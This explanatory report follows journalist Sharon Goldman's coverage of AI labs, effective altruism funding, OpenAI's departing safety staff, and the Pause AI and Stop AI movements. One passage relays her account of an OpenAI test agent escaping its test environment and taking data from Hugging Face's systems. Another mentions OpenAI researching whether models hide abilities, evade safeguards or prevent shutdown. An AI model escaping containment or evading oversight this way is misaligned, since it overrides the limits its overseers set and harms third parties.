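# Sharon Goldman's reporting on AI labs and safety debates

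## Sharon Goldman's career and the disputes she covers

Sharon Goldman is a US technology journalist who has covered artificial intelligence full time since April 2022. She wrote first for VentureBeat, a technology news site, and then for the business magazine Fortune. Since June 2026 she has run her own newsletter and podcast, Ground Level AI. She no longer works for Fortune, although it still lists her as its AI reporter on her author page.

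Goldman's work is useful as a record largely because she began covering AI about half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought the technology to the general public, on November 30, 2022. She has followed much the same companies and arguments ever since, so a reader can compare what people at a lab told her in 2023 with what the lab did in 2026. Many of these companies are frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train the most capable AI models. It is still one reporter's record, and for most of the period she was writing for business readers, which affects what she asked about.

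### From trade magazines to Ground Level AI

Goldman came to AI from business writing. According to *Fortune hires Goldman to cover artificial intelligence* (Talking Biz News, 2024), she freelanced for CIO.com, Business Insider, Adweek, Modern Jeweler, Workspan and Law.com, among others. She later described her AI coverage from that period as advice for senior executives, or accounts of how companies used older kinds of AI to forecast sales or spot patterns in their data.

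She joined VentureBeat in mid-April 2022, just after OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. That December, she described her first week in *From DALL-E 2 to ChatGPT*, a piece in her VentureBeat column, The AI Beat. The site's lead AI writer had left for TechCrunch before she could question him, and she was "panicking". She asked everyone who contacted her to start from the beginning and give her six months. By the time she wrote the column, she had written more than 120 stories and had interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, three of the researchers behind deep learning, the method current AI systems are built on.

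ChatGPT then drew many more reporters to AI, which had been a specialist beat. In the week of March 10 to 17, 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, Goldman wrote four of VentureBeat's five top stories, according to the site's *Top 5 stories of the week* (2023). The same piece lists her second in a ranking of the year's most-viewed AI journalists by Muck Rack, a media database company. The ranking, which her employer reported, measures audience rather than accuracy.

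Goldman left VentureBeat in March 2024. In her last column there, *The AI beat goes on with a farewell*, she wrote that she had started six months before ChatGPT's release, though counting from mid-April gives seven and a half. She announced her move to Fortune in a Substack post, *A new day, a new dawn, a new role*, and paused AI Extra, the personal newsletter she had been writing there.

At Fortune, Goldman co-wrote the magazine's AI newsletter, Eye on AI. The author changes from issue to issue, so readers who want her views have to check the byline. She opened the February 17, 2026 edition, for example, by saying she was filling in for her colleague Jeremy Kahn. She also revived her Substack under the name AI Side Notes. She describes it as a behind-the-scenes notebook for material that did not make it into her Fortune stories, according to *AI Side Notes with Sharon Goldman*, an entry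 in the newsletter directory Reletter.

The launch of Ground Level AI became public on June 16, 2026, when *Goldman launches Ground Level AI* (Roush, 2026) described Goldman as a former Fortune reporter. She planned to publish two or three times a week and to organize her work around the question "What happens when AI meets the real world?" Her list of subjects included infrastructure, security, policy and geopolitics, but not new models. She gave part of the reason to The Media Copilot, a podcast about AI and journalism: "To say you're covering AI today is like boiling the ocean."

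Goldman had begun to change subjects before she left. In March 2026 she published a post called "AI is bigger than the companies building it", and she spent much of that spring in rural towns where developers were building data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Readers will therefore find more about the labs and their critics in her early work than in her recent work, which is more about the people AI affects.

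### News reports, columns and features

Goldman writes in three forms, and they support different kinds of conclusion.

Her news reports establish what happened and who said what. On May 17, 2024, she and Kahn published one under the headline "Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety". (AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, often with a focus on future, more powerful systems.) The word "saying" matters because the report is good evidence that a senior researcher resigned and gave this reason, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI really had neglected safety. For that, one would want documents, the accounts of other staff and the company's answer.

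In columns and newsletters, Goldman writes in the first person and draws her own conclusions. *What OpenAI's OpenClaw hire says about the future of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) discusses OpenAI's hiring of Peter Steinberger, the developer of OpenClaw, a tool for running AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Readers can verify the hiring and still reject her judgment of what it means for the future of agents. *AI Side Notes with Sharon Goldman* is more informal still. Its spring 2026 posts include a complaint that Anthropic's coding tool was nowhere near ready for ordinary people, and one about the mistakes AI image programs make with human anatomy. She presents these as one user's experiences.

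Goldman also reports long features on site. Her trip to Richland Parish, Louisiana, where Meta is building a data center called Hyperion, led to four pieces in different formats. She posted a reporting notebook the day after she got home, then published a feature of about 4,000 words. An edition of Eye on AI, *Inside Meta's chaotic AI boomtown in rural Louisiana*, followed on March 26, 2026. Two days later, she published a Substack post on what a piece of that length says about journalism, arguing that being there in person matters more as AI generates more of what people read. Because all four pieces draw on the same trip, they are not independent sources on Hyperion.

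Goldman's features are the strongest evidence of what a place was like and what people there believed. She has reported on site in Louisiana, Michigan and Texas, and the hosts of the podcast Bare Knuckles and Brass Tacks, in *What the AI datacenter build out looks like from the ground up*, credited her with long hours in council and planning meetings. Her visits cannot show how the projects will turn out, as she acknowledged on the podcast. She said developers had finished hardly any of the very large AI sites, so nobody could yet tell what would happen to a town once the construction workers left.

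Her spoken remarks carry less weight than the material above. In the same spring 2026 interview, she described a flood of conspiracy theories in local Facebook groups, where people believed data centers were tools for mass surveillance or population control. She said she planned to report on this but had not yet done so. She is well placed to notice such theories, but her account is only a lead until the reporting exists.

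### How she says she works

The fullest account of her reading habits is in Bospar's *What One of AI's Best-Sourced Reporters Actually Reads* (2026). Bospar is a public relations firm and the piece doubles as advice on how to pitch stories to her, so only her quoted words are useful. She reads X because the AI world is there and it gives her a sense of what people close to events are thinking. But she distrusts it because "there's so many people with very serious agendas." After more than four years of daily coverage, she still tries to find out who a poster is and what that person wants. She named Elon Musk as an easy case because his interests are well known, then extended the warning to AI researchers. She also reads The Economist, The Times, The Journal and the Financial Times. For narrow subjects, she relies on specialists such as Nathan Lambert, who works on open-source AI, and Joshua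 Saxe, a security expert formerly at Meta.

This habit matters more in AI than on many other beats. A person who warns about a technology may own shares in a company that sells it, and a researcher who plays down the danger may work for a competitor. Knowing about these interests tells a reporter what to check next, though it doesn't show that a claim is false.

Goldman told Bospar that sources can start by talking to her off the record. Companies also offer her access. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic gave her an exclusive interview with Logan Graham, who leads the team that stress-tests its most advanced models. Such an exclusive is worth having, but the company chooses who tells the story and when.

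Less information is available about Goldman's own use of AI. The Media Copilot's show notes list "How Sharon uses AI as a reporting partner, editor, and research assistant" among the topics of its interview with her. The wording is the show's, and it describes roles but no specific tasks. The tasks matter because using AI to find a court filing raises few worries, but relying on its summary instead of reading the filing could put an error into print.

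Her handling of claims that would suit her story is better evidence of her method. One of the Bare Knuckles hosts, citing a colleague of hers at Fortune, told her that the hardware in AI data centers is essentially worthless after about three years. That would have strengthened the case of the towns she had been writing about, but she answered that it was not quite right, because Nvidia chips three to five years old still do plenty of work. She was just as firm that data centers are not surveillance centers, and that a town cannot refuse any project it dislikes, since zoning law limits the town as well as the developer.

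She has been less consistent about language. In the December 2022 column she promised to do her best to follow the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's guidelines for reporting on robots and AI, in which he urges journalists to keep human responsibility in view and avoid describing computers as if they were people. In the Bospar interview she explained how an OpenAI test agent had broken out of its enclosed test environment and taken data from the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. She said the agent was determined, "like a good student", and had made the decision completely autonomously. Her quick spoken summary was vivid but left out the people who built the test and set the agent's goal.

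Goldman is blunt about her failures to foresee developments in AI. In the 2022 column, she says she "completely dropped the ball" on AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and came late to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. On February 26, 2026, after three years immersed in AI, she published a post titled "Oops, I missed it again", which opens with the Graham interview. Its subtitle said, in effect, that this immersion had not made AI's turning points easier to predict. A few months later, on Bare Knuckles, she suggested that more efficient models and chips might make the giant data centers less necessary within a few years. She called this a prediction but then put it as something she wondered about, which seems appropriate given how she judges her own record.

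### Open models, company promises and two kinds of harm

Three disputes run through her coverage. They overlap, and the same people turn up in more than one.

The first dispute concerns who may hold the technology. Training a model produces weights, the numbers the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models to itself and sells access, which lets it watch for misuse, add safeguards and withdraw a model that proves dangerous. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models open source, although the developer may still withhold the training data and code. Supporters of open release say that it lets outsiders inspect models, lets businesses keep their data in house and stops a few companies from controlling a basic technology. Opponents answer that nobody can recall weights once they have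 spread, and that users can remove a model's safeguards with a little further training. The two sides disagree most about how much more harm a bad actor could do with today's models than without them.

Goldman often covers the commercial side of this argument. In April 2024, soon after she joined Fortune, she reported that open-source AI was booming while corporate customers still mostly chose GPT-4. She also wrote a story about the security side, which concerns how labs should guard their weights against theft, and later revisited that story in public.

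Another dispute is over whether to rely on AI companies' own promises or on laws. Frontier labs publish commitments about how they will test and release their models. A company can write these quickly and with full knowledge of its own systems, but it can also change them when a competitor pulls ahead, and no outsider can enforce them. A law binds everyone, but legislators work slowly, may misjudge the technology and hear a great deal from the companies they propose to regulate. Most labs say they favor some regulation, so the dispute is usually about a particular bill, or about whether a company's own proposal would constrain it at all. In April 2026 Goldman wrote for Fortune about policy ideas from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for a "New Deal" to meet the arrival of superintelligence. Critics told her the ideas were a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

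The oldest of the three disputes is about which harms deserve attention. Several frontier labs are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Its definition is disputed, so people can agree about what existing systems do and still disagree about how near AGI is. Some researchers believe AGI would bring existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable, permanent catastrophe. Much of AI safety grew out of this worry. AI ethics covers work on harms that AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and the misuse of people's data or labor.

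A person can care about both existential risk and the harm AI does now, but the two camps compete for money, legislators' attention and influence over how the public understands the problem. Those who stress existential risk argue that humanity couldn't recover from extinction, so work to prevent it has to start before the danger is proven. Their critics reply that the forecasts are speculative, that biased hiring programs already harm people, and that talk of all-powerful AI is good advertising for the companies selling it. Funding intensifies the dispute, because many funders of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, give priority to AI risk. They have paid for a good part of the research on it and for some of the people who advise governments.

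When Goldman listed her subjects at the end of 2022, nearly all the harms she included were current: hiring tools under scrutiny, deepfakes, and programs that claim to read emotions. She also mentioned that summer's argument over whether an AI could be sentient, but not human extinction or effective altruism.

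## Reporting on extinction risk and effective altruism

By April 2023, Goldman was writing about extinction risk and effective altruism (EA) in her column. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in large-scale AI development. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had signed it. In her VentureBeat column *The strange new world of AI power politics and the pause*, Goldman admitted that she had spent months trying to work out how to cover the "confusing, kinda creepy, semi-scary corners" of AI, by which she meant existential risk and the movements around it, including EA.

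Part of Goldman's difficulty was that the executives she usually wrote for wanted to know whether AI could improve customer service and did not worry about human extinction. But people at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind held strong views about AGI, and Goldman thought most of the public didn't know about these views or understand what they meant. She asked on Twitter what a reporter trying to be balanced should do. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, replied that a political agenda lay behind much of what passed for technical discussion. Rich Harang, a security architect at Nvidia, suggested asking people who warned about extinction what practical experience they had. That is a reasonable question, but it doesn't separate the two camps, since within two months the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among those giving the warning.

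### The extinction statement and its critics

On May 30, 2023, hundreds of experts, including the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement about the "risk of extinction" from AI. The next day VentureBeat published an article about the objections of researchers who thought such warnings did harm. Goldman very probably wrote it, since one of its sentences appears again, almost word for word, in her column that December.

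Sara Hooker, head of the nonprofit research lab Cohere for AI, said extinction had been a "fringe topic" at a large machine-learning conference earlier that month. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, objected that the people who warn loudest about extinction were already among the best funded and could sway governments and philanthropy. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face added that the warnings help AI companies argue that they should write the rules.

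Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University, said that organizations that warn of extinction raise money by convincing donors that the danger is real. He didn't question their sincerity, and he said that researchers like him have a similar incentive because they get grants by promising that AI will bring benefits.

The article is good evidence of what one side of the rift between AI ethics and AI safety thought. It is weaker evidence of how many researchers agreed, because it relies on the impressions of the people interviewed and includes no interviews with signatories.

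Goldman then interviewed Kyunghyun Cho, a New York University professor who had worked under Bengio, for VentureBeat's *Top AI researcher dismisses AI extinction fears, challenges 'hero scientist' narrative*. Cho complained that recent Senate hearings had produced no proposals on the harms AI was already causing. He also disliked how the press treated Hinton and Bengio as lone heroes in a field that thousands of people had built. He said he avoided giving his own view of the risks because people would put too much weight on it.

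In that interview, Goldman pointed out that the Center for AI Safety, which had released the extinction statement, got more than 90% of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was the largest funder in the EA movement. So Goldman was already tracking Open Philanthropy's funding in mid-2023.

### Who decides when AGI has arrived

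That fall the debate turned to OpenAI's board. While Sam Altman was still one of its six members, VentureBeat drew attention to a line in an OpenAI blog post: "The board determines when we've attained AGI." Gizmodo picked up the point, crediting VentureBeat but no particular reporter. OpenAI defined AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves a lot to judgment. The decision also mattered commercially because Microsoft's license covered only technology that fell short of AGI.

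On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Confino (2023), writing in Fortune before Goldman worked there, explained in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that even Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in the company, had no say.

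Goldman (2024) returned to the AGI decision the following July. The board that would now make it had eight members, including Altman. Of the outside directors who had fired him, only Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, remained. She rightly pointed out that OpenAI had presented its board as a check on the company, but a dispute of less than a week was enough to change the board's membership.

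### The story she missed

In mid-December 2023, Goldman published *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* in VentureBeat. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told her he spent almost half his time protecting one file, the weights of the company's model Claude. He said Anthropic was less worried about losing valuable property than about criminals, terrorists or hostile states getting a powerful technology.

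Her other main sources were Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who had written a new report on the subject with three others for RAND, a think tank that advises the US government. They had identified about 40 ways to steal weights and had evidence that attackers already used such methods. Nevo was not worried about the models available then, but he thought it plausible that within two years models would matter to national security, for example by helping someone develop a biological weapon.

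Goldman included researchers at Stanford and Princeton who disagreed, arguing that there was little evidence that open models added much risk beyond what closed models and older technology already posed. She also included William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, who said it was too late to control weights anyway. The disagreement continued in July 2026, when Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) described Anthropic as the industry's clearest public skeptic of releasing the weights of frontier models.

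The day after her article appeared, Politico reported that RAND researchers had helped to shape President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to tell the government how they protected their weights. It also reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. Goldman read it, searched the Effective Altruism Forum and wrote a column for VentureBeat in which she said that, at least in part, "I missed the story". Among the links she set out were these:

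- Open Philanthropy had helped to fund both the weights report and the RAND center that Nevo directed.
- Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive and another of the report's authors, sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with the power to choose a growing share of Anthropic's board. His term ended that month.
- Clinton had spoken at an EA-funded security event in August and ran a book club for people in information security who were sympathetic to EA.
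- Open Philanthropy had given $100 million to a Georgetown University think tank that employed Helen Toner, one of the directors who had fired Altman.

Nevo told her that none of this should be surprising, because until recently EA had been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably come across it. He found Politico's tone conspiratorial. He said that neither he nor his center had been directly involved in the executive order, and that its provisions on weights were already among the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the White House months before his report.

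In January 2024, Goldman published a follow-up in VentureBeat featuring people outside both EA and its opposite, effective accelerationism, whose supporters want AI developed as fast as possible. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, did not believe language models posed an existential threat. He said Cohere guarded its model weights because losing them would hurt its business. He also argued that EA gives people a moral excuse for getting very rich. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, likewise kept his company's weights secret for commercial reasons and doubted that they were what bad actors most needed. He saw thoughtful work in the EA movement along with "less grounded fear-mongering".

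Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, said neither EA nor its opposite was much help in making policy, but denied that anyone could push an ideology through RAND. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, agreed that the risks were serious. He rejected the idea that EA had duped officials, saying the Pentagon had been working on AI safety long before "self-promoted 'effective altruists'" came to Washington.

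Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk firm Eurasia Group, thought it was wrong to assume that companies wanted to secure model weights purely for cynical reasons. But he said that once people see the end of the world as a realistic possibility, every other risk looks insignificant. His forecasts that day were mixed. He expected GPT-5 before the November 2024 election, but OpenAI released it in August 2025.

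### What the funding links show

Goldman was right that her readers needed to know about the links. RAND's chief executive had helped to write the report and held a position of trust at Anthropic, but in her first article RAND seemed to be an outside source supporting Anthropic's account. Two sources with such close ties provide weaker confirmation than two independent ones, and readers had no way of seeing those ties.

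The links do not show that the report was wrong. A security engineer can check whether attackers use a given method without knowing who paid for the research. Even Frosst and Shoham, who had no sympathy for EA's fears, restricted access to their own weights. Both sides thought companies should protect their weights, but they disagreed about how much damage a thief could do with them, and the grants are not evidence on that question.

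Nevo's reply is a strong defense of individuals. If EA people made up much of a small field, an EA connection tells us little about any one researcher in it. The reply is less reassuring about the field as a whole, because a dominant funder can influence which questions researchers study without asking for a particular answer. In *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024), for example, Open Philanthropy reported giving RAND another $2.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion and explained that it had been impressed by his earlier work. Funding a person whose judgment it already trusted is still a form of influence, though quite different from paying for a conclusion.

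His denial about the executive order was also narrower than it may have seemed, because he spoke only for himself and his center. In September 2024, a letter to Matheny on the Senate Commerce Committee's website cited Politico's reporting that RAND's "senior information scientist" and others had given the White House substantial written drafts. They had reportedly worked mainly on Section 4, which contains the rule on weights. Politico had used that title for Jeff Alstott, one of Nevo's co-authors. The letter is a hostile source, written to accuse RAND of helping Big Tech, but according to it, RAND's spokesperson acknowledged providing initial recommendations for some provisions.

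Several of Goldman's details need correcting or qualifying:

- She called Holden Karnofsky the chief executive of Open Philanthropy. He had been co-chief executive, but by December 2023 Alexander Berger held the post alone and Karnofsky was working on AI strategy.
- She wrote in both articles that OpenAI's outside directors all had EA connections. This is clear for Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, and for Tasha McCauley, who had served on the board of an EA charity. The case for D'Angelo is thin. He sat on the board of Asana, Moskovitz's software company, which connects him to a donor but hardly to a movement.
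- She described all five authors of the weights report as strongly connected to EA, but gave specific evidence for only three of them. In January she also called Lahav a RAND researcher, whereas in the final report Nevo, Karpur and colleagues list him at a separate company, Pattern Labs.

She also left out Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, which may be the most important financial link, though she mentioned that FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, had owned a stake in the company. Moskovitz, whose fortune helped pay for the research on guarding weights, therefore stood to gain if Anthropic did well. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient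 Giving the same year.

Some people in the EA movement thought the press applied a double standard. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing a later Politico story, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, complained that its reporter treated industry lobbying as normal but philanthropy as "weird and possibly nefarious". This criticism applies less to Goldman, who told readers that Frosst's and Shoham's companies competed with Anthropic and OpenAI. Her wording is easier to criticize, because she wrote in the December column that "many" call EA's adherents cult-like, without naming anyone who did, and used nearly the same phrase in a news report three months later.

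### From Washington to the protest movement

That news report was VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment of 'effective altruist' AI researcher*. NIST, the US government's standards agency, housed the new AI Safety Institute. At least two anonymous sources told Goldman that staff were threatening to resign because the institute was about to appoint Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher whose ties to EA they feared would damage its objectivity. She did not say whether the sources worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to resign, so "revolt" may be too strong. She also quoted Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

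The Commerce Department appointed Christiano anyway. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quoted an April 2024 Ars Technica article that described the staff opposition as rumors and Goldman's report as controversial.

Also in March 2024, Goldman reported in VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* that Beall, one of her January sources, had left his consulting firm, Gladstone AI, to start what he believed was the first super PAC for AI safety. (A super PAC is a US campaign group that can raise unlimited sums.) It launched on the day Gladstone published a report on AI dangers that Beall had co-written and the State Department had commissioned for $250,000. Gladstone said it had no part in the timing. In January, Beall had stressed that Gladstone took no philanthropic money. When Goldman now asked whether he would seek money from EA organizations,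 he said only that he wanted as broad a coalition as possible.

In 2025, Jessica Mathews and Goldman reported for Fortune that Anthropic had hired Karnofsky to work on its safety strategy. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Goldman had mentioned the marriage as a "fun fact" in 2023, but the 2025 article put it in the headline. By then the marriage raised a question of corporate governance that readers could care about whatever they thought of EA.

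Goldman has also written about Leopold Aschenbrenner, who turned his beliefs about AGI into an investment strategy. He worked for FTX's charitable fund and then for OpenAI, and in 2024 he published a widely read series of essays predicting AGI within a few years. Goldman profiled him in October 2025, and in March 2026 she explained in Fortune why his hedge fund was betting on power companies and Bitcoin miners. Aschenbrenner gains if other investors come to share his forecast, but unlike most people who make predictions about AI, he also loses money if he is wrong.

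The following month, Goldman covered the protest movement that had grown out of the 2023 pause letter. On April 10, 2026, someone attacked Altman's San Francisco home with an incendiary weapon, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. He had posted in the online forums of two groups with similar names. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) explains how the groups differ.

Joep Meindertsma founded Pause AI in the Netherlands in May 2023. He took its name from the Future of Life Institute's letter, and the institute is now its largest single funder. Pause AI campaigns through lawful protest and lobbying. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate Pause AI US, said she had thrown out two men because they wanted to break the law. The two founded Stop AI in 2024 and protested at OpenAI's offices. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that one of the founders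 was threatening to kill people there. Stop AI said it had removed both men that year and had always been committed to nonviolence.

Both groups said the suspect had never been a member. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) includes details that Goldman's article lacks. The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public server over about two years. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had given him a warning over one they found ambiguous. After the attack, a moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does when it bans someone, but stopped when colleagues realized that investigators might need them.

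Goldman's sources disagreed about how much responsibility such groups bear. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticized them, said that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people even if nobody mentions violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping campaigners for regulation together with violent extremists. He thought ignoring people's concerns could push some of them toward violence. Pause AI similarly argued in its statement that without peaceful groups, frightened people would act alone with nobody to restrain them.

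The suspect's history partly supports each side. According to Stop AI, he asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, was told yes, and stopped posting there. He evidently found the movement's message compelling, and the forum's rules kept him from discussing violence there, but neither group drew him into peaceful campaigning.

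## Reporting on safety inside OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

Protesters outside OpenAI had little way of knowing how the company treated safety internally, but soon after Goldman joined Fortune in 2024, employees who knew began to resign and say why.

### OpenAI's safety researchers leave

Jan Leike was one of two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than humans. He resigned in May 2024, days after the other leader, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. In *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (2024), Goldman and Kahn quoted Leike's posts on X, in which he said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time. Sutskever's farewell post was much friendlier, and he said he was confident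 that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial".

The article relied on these posts and on a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team. It included no comment from OpenAI. According to *End of an Era*, in the newsletter Obsolete, Fortune later reported that the team never received the 20% of computing power the company had promised it. That report supports Leike better than his own post does, because it concerns a specific promise.

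In *Exodus at OpenAI*, published on August 26, 2024, Goldman reported that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left within several months. Her source, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit that April, said that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained. By his count, roughly 14 people, or about 47%, had left.

Eleven of the departures can be checked, because Goldman named ten people who had left, including Leike, Sutskever and co-founder John Schulman, and Kokotajlo had left too. But Kokotajlo is the only source for the totals of 30 and 16, and he no longer worked at the company when he gave them, although he still had friends doing safety work there. The headline properly attributed the claim by ending with "says former researcher".

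Kokotajlo didn't think the departures were coordinated. He described "people sort of individually giving up" as OpenAI turned toward products. He said he couldn't speak for all of them, but suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on research about AGI's risks and said the company's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what researchers could publish.

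Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI and had just co-signed a letter accusing it of bad faith over a California AI bill. But he had risked a lot of money to be able to speak. Obsolete recounts that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements or lose their vested equity, and that Kokotajlo refused to sign and told Vox about it. Those agreements help explain why a reporter might find only one former employee willing to give a number on the record.

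OpenAI did not respond before publication, but the next day Goldman added a statement in which the company defended its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate about risk. The parts she quoted did not dispute the count. The article did note that some of the remaining researchers had moved to other teams where they could do similar work, that other staff worked on the safety of current models, and that OpenAI had set up a new safety committee. Goldman also noted that researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought the focus on AGI risk was overblown, so losing these specialists would matter less to them.

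That October, the newsletter Obsolete wrote that Fortune had reported that "more than half" of the AGI safety employees had left. By Kokotajlo's numbers, at least two more people would have had to leave for that to be true. The newsletter also left out his name, presenting one former employee's estimate as a fact Fortune had established.

Obsolete was covering the resignation of Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, and the end of the team he advised. Brundage's account supports part of what Kokotajlo said. Brundage wrote that the limits on what he could publish had "become too much" and that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. But he thought some limits were reasonable, said OpenAI's leaders would probably agree with him about readiness, and encouraged people who cared about safety to work there.

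### OpenAI's promises

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the severe dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would no longer test models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. OpenAI said it would handle that risk through its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by watching for misuse after release. In the article, Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate monopolies, criticized the decision.

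The objection has some force, since monitoring finds a propaganda campaign only after it has begun. But OpenAI added checks as well as removing one. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company would start researching whether models can hide their abilities, evade safeguards, copy themselves or prevent a shutdown. Fortune's headline, which said OpenAI "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk", did not mention this research.

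OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* also says the company won't deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient, after advice from a group of its own leaders.

### The fight over OpenAI's restructuring

Former employees also objected to OpenAI's plan to free its business from the control of its nonprofit parent. Goldman wrote two stories about them for Fortune in April 2025. The first reported that twelve had asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and that one of them called Altman a "person of low integrity". The second, published twelve days later, covered an open letter in which former employees told California's attorney general that the plan was a "palpable threat" to the nonprofit's mission. Between the two stories, she wrote that OpenAI had appointed well-known advisers to the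 nonprofit just when it needed support for the plan.

OpenAI changed its plan that May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It completed the restructuring in October 2025, and the nonprofit kept formal control of the new for-profit company. That formally met the former employees' main objection, though the 2023 board crisis had already shown that formal control can carry little real power.

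Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted more than that. In February 2025 a group of investors he led offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and OpenAI's board turned it down. His lawsuit, which accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose, went to trial in spring 2026. A nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). The technology site The Decoder (2026) pointed out that the jurors answered only the questions about timing and never reached his accusations. The verdict therefore doesn't establish whether Musk or the former employees were right about the company's conduct. Musk said he would appeal.

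On June 15, 2026, a federal judge dismissed a separate case in which Musk's AI company, xAI, accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. The judge ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026).

### Anthropic's red team, Meta's new lab and other claims

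A red team attacks its own organization's systems to find weaknesses. The full title of Goldman's *Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models* (2025) also describes the team as "burnishing the company's reputation for safety". Anthropic's team, led by Logan Graham, was unusual because its job was both to test the company's models and to publicize what it found. Jen Weedon, a lecturer at Columbia University who studies red teams, told Goldman that a team's position in the company shapes its incentives.

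The two purposes don't necessarily conflict. In a newsletter that May, Goldman had argued that the public deserves to know when a model misbehaves, and a team with orders to publish helps with that. But a frightening result can also advertise how powerful a model is and how careful its maker has been. Anthropic chooses what to publish, so readers can't tell from the published findings alone which of the team's findings were left out.

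In April 2025, some insiders told Goldman that Meta's long-standing AI research lab was "dying a slow death", while Meta called it "a new beginning". That June, Meta put about $14 billion into Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI and other rivals, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. Goldman described the effort as a "scramble to keep pace" and wrote in August that Meta's investors would still want advertising revenue. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at the old lab, and LeCun, the lab's founder, left soon afterward.

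Other companies were talking less about AGI. On August 25, 2025, Fortune published Goldman's article saying that talk of AGI was "out" in Silicon Valley, although worries about very powerful AI remained. Five days earlier, she had written about Meta's race to "superintelligence", which usually means something more capable than AGI. So the industry had changed its vocabulary more than its ambitions. Dropping the term is also convenient for the labs, because a company that never says it is building AGI can't be held to a date or a definition.

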